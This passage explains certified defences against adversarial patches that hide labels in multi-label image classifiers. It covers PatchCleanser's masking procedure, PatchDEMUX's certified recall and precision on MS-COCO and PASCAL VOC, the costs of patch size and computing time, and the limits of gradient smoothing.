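Distance may affect suppression differently from an attack with a destination class. As the camera moves away, the patch looks smaller and has less effect, but the object also looks smaller and its label's logit falls. Suppose the classifier reports a label when its logit is above 0. At close range the logit might be 5 and the patch might lower it by 3, so the label survives. Further away the logit might be 2 and the drop 2.5, so the label disappears. Even further away, the classifier may miss the object without any patch. Yuan and Zhang correct for such failures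 by subtracting the failure rate for unpatched images in the same range of views. The suppression rate already excludes images in which the classifier misses the object without a patch, but an experimenter has to apply that exclusion separately at each distance.

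## What can be guaranteed against a patch that hides a label?

A measured suppression rate covers only the patches that an experimenter tried, and a better patch could suppress the label more often. A certified defence proves, for a given test image, that the answer stays correct whatever the patch contains and wherever it lies, as long as the patch is no larger than an assumed size. The best published guarantee for a multi-label classifier assumes a patch that covers 2% of the image. At a setting where half of the true labels are certain to survive, it guarantees only that 56% of the reported labels are correct. The guarantee is weaker still for one label named in advance.

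### Covering a patch without knowing where it is

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, hide parts of the image behind masks and check whether the classifier's answer changes. At least one mask has to cover the whole patch, wherever it is. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, they calculate the step s between masks and the width m of each mask as

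s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A square patch covering 2% of a 224-pixel image is 32 pixels wide. With six positions along each side, the step is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide. A patch that starts at pixel 32 just fits under the mask covering pixels 0 to 63, and one that starts at pixel 33 fits under the next mask. There are 36 masks in all, and each covers about 8% of the image.

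The defence doesn't know which mask covers the patch, so it compares the answers. Xiang and colleagues designed the procedure for single-label classifiers, but it is easiest to follow with only two possible answers, "dog" and "no dog":

1. Run the classifier on 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each copy that gave the minority answer and add every mask to it in turn. If the answer never changes, return it.
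3. If no minority copy passes this test, return the majority answer.

To certify a test photograph of a dog, the experimenter runs the classifier on the clean image with every pair of masks applied. 36 masks give 666 combinations, including each mask on its own. If the classifier predicts "dog" every time, no patch of the assumed size can remove the label.

The mask that covers the patch leaves the same picture as it would have left without the patch, so that copy still gives "dog". If all 36 copies give the same answer, that answer must therefore be "dog". If "no dog" is the minority answer, each copy that gave it fails the second step, because one of the added masks covers the patch and changes the answer to "dog". The majority answer, "dog", then stands. If "no dog" is the majority answer, the copy with the covered patch is in the minority, and it passes the second step because every pair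 of masks that includes the one over the patch gives "dog".

This test requires the true label, so it can certify images in a labelled test set but not new pictures from a camera. The certified share of the test set estimates the share to expect in use. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer and a square patch covering 2% of the image, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of test images, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier method. The defence lowered accuracy on clean images only from 84.8% to 83.9%.

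### A separate certificate for each label

In PatchDEMUX, Jacob and colleagues apply a single-label defence to each class's yes-or-no decision. Their experiments use the masking procedure above. A true label that passes the test is a guaranteed true positive (TP). They count a true label that fails as missed (a false negative, FN) and an absent label that fails as wrongly reported (a false positive, FP). The totals give two lower bounds:

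certified recall = TP / (TP + FN)

certified precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Suppose a photograph shows a person, a dog and a car. "Person" and "dog" pass, "car" fails, and one absent label, "truck", also fails. Certified recall and certified precision are then both 2/3. For a whole dataset, Jacob and colleagues sum the counts over all images before dividing.

Certified recall means little without the precision at the same decision threshold. Lowering the threshold helps the classifier detect true labels in masked images, but it also makes it report more labels that are absent. At a threshold of zero, a classifier for the 80 classes of MS-COCO reports every class for every image. No patch can then hide a label, but precision is below 4% because each image has only about 2.9 true labels on average.

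Jacob and colleagues therefore tried many thresholds and averaged the precision over recalls from 25% to 100%. Their average precision pools all classes, unlike the class-by-class measure described earlier. They tested about 41,000 images from MS-COCO and 5,000 from PASCAL VOC. The table gives the results, in per cent, for a vision transformer with 36 masks and a patch covering about 2% of the image.

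| Average precision | MS-COCO | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no defence | 91.146 | 96.140 |
| Clean images, with the defence | 85.276 | 92.593 |
| Certified, each label separately | 41.763 | 54.904 |
| Certified, allowing for the patch's location | 44.902 | 56.030 |

The averages hide a steep decline. The next table shows the precision on MS-COCO at three levels of recall, again in per cent.

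| Recall | Clean images, with the defence | Certified, each label separately | Certified, allowing for location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99.9 | 95.4 | 95.7 |
| 50% | 99.2 | 51.0 | 56.0 |
| 75% | 87.8 | 22.7 | 26.4 |

To guarantee three quarters of the true labels, an owner has to accept a worst case of nearly three false labels for every true one.

### Why the bound is lower than an attack would be

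The fall from 85.3% to 44.9% on MS-COCO is a worst case, not the measured effect of an attack. Jacob and colleagues did not need to optimise a patch, because the certified figure holds for any patch. They assume that an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier makes a new patch for every image, and that the classifier gets every label without a certificate wrong. A universal patch would almost certainly cause a smaller fall.

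The masks also hide much more of the picture than the patch does. In the 224-pixel example, two neighbouring masks can cover all of an object 90 pixels wide and 60 high, while the patch can cover at most 19% of it. The certificate fails if the classifier misses the object when the masks cover it, even if no patch could have hidden it from the undefended classifier. Jacob and colleagues say this sensitivity probably explains the gap and note that many objects in MS-COCO are small.

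The same test can limit the suppression rate for a single class. If the defended classifier reports "dog" in 900 clean images of dogs and 500 of those labels are certified, then

highest possible suppression rate = 1 − 500 / 900 = 44%

This limit holds for any patch of the assumed size. The published tables pool all the classes, so they don't give the limit for "dog" or any other single label. A label's limit could be far from the average, since large objects should remain recognizable under the masks more often than small ones.

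### One patch cannot be in two places

Certifying each label separately is too pessimistic when there is only one patch. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a photograph with a dog, a bicycle and people. A patch in the bottom left corner might hide the dog and the bicycle, and a patch near the top might hide the people.

| Position of the patch | Dog | Bicycle | People | Labels at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
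| Bottom left | At risk | At risk | Safe | 2 |
| Near the top | Safe | Safe | At risk | 1 |
| Elsewhere | Safe | Safe | Safe | 0 |

All three labels fail the separate test because each is at risk somewhere, so certified recall is zero. But no single position threatens more than two of them. At least one label must survive, and certified recall rises to 1/3. In general, if λ_i(r) is 1 when label i is safe from a patch at position r and 0 otherwise, the largest number of labels that one patch can remove is

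max over r of Σ_i (1 − λ_i(r))

with the sum running over the true labels.

This improves the total without protecting any particular label. An attacker who wants to remove "people" puts the patch near the top and doesn't need to remove the dog or the bicycle. A label named in advance is protected only if λ_i(r) is 1 at every position, which is the original, separate test. The location-aware figures are therefore too optimistic for suppression of a named label, and they no longer hold if the attacker can use two patches.

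For the total number of missing labels, however, 44.9% is slightly too pessimistic. It combines the worst patch position for removing labels with the worst for adding them, and one patch may not be able to occupy both. When Jacob and colleagues considered only the position that removes the most labels, certified average precision on MS-COCO was 46.0%.

Accounting for location helps least with small objects. If two masks together make the classifier miss a label, the procedure treats the positions under either mask as vulnerable. If one mask covers a whole dog and the label disappears, adding any other mask won't normally bring it back. Every pair that includes the first mask then fails, so every position counts as vulnerable, even those far from the dog.

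The defended classifier would miss this dog even without a patch. It answers "no dog" on the copy where a mask hides the dog, and since further masks don't change that answer, the second step returns it. The defence can therefore suppress correct labels, which probably explains part of the drop in precision at 75% recall from 96.1% to 87.8% on clean MS-COCO images.

An owner who worries only about missed objects could instead report a label if the classifier finds it in any of the 36 one-mask copies. A patch then can't remove the label as long as at least one mask that covers the patch leaves the label in the output. If one mask hides a dog, the dog label would still be protected from patches elsewhere in the picture. However, a patch meant to add a false label would need to succeed in only one of the 36 copies. No experiment described here has tested this rule, but it shows that protecting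 against suppression alone requires less than protecting against every kind of error.

Some defences guarantee only that they will raise an alarm if an image has been attacked. Xiang and colleagues compared their method with one such defence, Minority Reports, which checks whether predictions on masked copies of an image disagree. Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image, but an attacker can trigger its alarm every time and so stop it from giving any answer.

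### Patch size, shape and computing time

The guarantee disappears if the real patch is larger than the assumed one, and assuming a larger patch weakens it. The table shows average precision on MS-COCO, in per cent, using 36 masks and a classifier with no special training for the defence.

| Assumed patch size | Clean images, with the defence | Certified, allowing for location |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of the image | 85.7 | 51.2 |
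| 2% | 83.8 | 38.0 |
| 8% | 80.1 | 19.7 |
| 32% | 70.0 | 6.2 |

Many of the patches in the transfer experiments are too large for the 2% guarantee. Those of Labarbarie and colleagues cover 10% to 16% of the image. An owner who wanted a guarantee against patches of that size would have to accept a certified average precision below 20%. The clean results decline much more slowly, so they can't be used to judge how much protection remains.

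A patch's shape also affects whether an image can be certified, because a square mask can't cover a long, thin patch of the same area. Xiang and colleagues added masks of other shapes and tested them on 500 ImageNet images. They certified 68.2% of the images against a square patch covering 1% of the image, but only 49.8% against any rectangle of up to that area. They certified 45.8% against two square patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single square patch of 2%.

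Further training can recover some of the loss. Jacob and colleagues continued training the classifier on images covered by the pair of masks that a quick search found most harmful. For a 2% patch, this raised certified average precision from 38.0% to 44.9%, the figure in the main results, and the defended classifier's clean result from 83.8% to 85.3%. The PASCAL VOC classifier did better than this even without the extra training, which they attribute to the smaller number of classes.

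The main practical drawback is the time each image takes. The next table gives the median time per image on MS-COCO and the average precision on clean images. The precision figures come from the classifier without the extra training and the times come from the classifier with it, but both have the same architecture.

| Masks | Time per image | Average precision, clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 ms | 91.4% |
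| 4 | 317 ms | 78.7% |
| 16 | 1,892 ms | 82.5% |
| 36 | 5,669 ms | 83.8% |

The full defence takes about 180 times as long as the undefended classifier, which is far too slow for a moving car. Using 16 masks instead of 36 saves two thirds of the time and lowers both clean and certified average precision by at most 2 points. Using only four masks lowers precision more because each mask must cover about a third of the image.

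The time doesn't grow in proportion to the number of classes, because one run of the network gives the answers for every class. Protecting a single class with 36 masks took 1,451 ms, about a quarter of the time for all 80 classes. With more classes, the masked copies are more likely to disagree about at least one, which makes the second step necessary. An owner concerned about one label could save time by defending only that label.

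Xiang and colleagues suggest running the masked copies in parallel on several processors, or defending only some frames of a video. *PatchCURE* (2023) adapts masking so that it can also be applied to features from partway through a network, which avoids repeating the earlier layers for every mask. PatchDEMUX could in principle use this version, because it accepts any certified single-label defence.

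### Smoothing the patch instead

Heuristic defences need less computation but offer no proof of robustness. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) describes one that smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they do in many patches, before the image reaches the classifier. Unlike adversarial training, it requires no retraining. It acts on the image, whereas a label-consistency check examines the classifier's output.

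Labarbarie and colleagues tested smoothing against patches made on Swin networks. The table gives the mean targeted success rate on other single-label networks, not a suppression rate.

| Patch objective | No defence | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching, exact | 21.14% | 16.39% |
| Distribution matching, sliced | 22.56% | 14.75% |
| Feature point | 9.30% | 6.56% |
| LaVAN | 2.58% | 0.95% |
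| Log-probability (Brown) | 2.12% | 1.03% |

Smoothing reduced the success of the log-probability patch by about half and the success of exact distribution matching by less than a quarter. This doesn't establish that smoothing works better against boundary-based patches in general, because the ones made on Swin hardly transferred to begin with. The log-probability patches made on EfficientNet transferred far better and would have been a fairer test.

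The averages also hide a failure on ConvNeXt networks, where smoothing raised the success rate of exact distribution matching from 17.7% to 21.4%. Smoothing may have removed useful detail from the rest of the picture, leaving the classifier with less evidence for the real object. This would matter particularly for suppression, because losing that detail could remove a correct label even without a patch. An experimenter would need to measure how many labels disappear when clean images are smoothed.

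Smoothing had almost no effect on printed patches. It lowered the success of exact distribution matching from 12.59% to 12.41% for the "bird house" patches that Labarbarie and colleagues printed and scanned. Printing and scanning had probably already softened the sharp contrasts that the defence detects.

None of these patches was designed to get past smoothing. Heuristic defences, including smoothing, have failed against patches designed to defeat them, so *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) proposed a defence with provable guarantees. According to the survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), this defence guaranteed higher accuracy than was measured with smoothing under attack. It was practical only for small networks and low-resolution images, a limit that masking has since removed.
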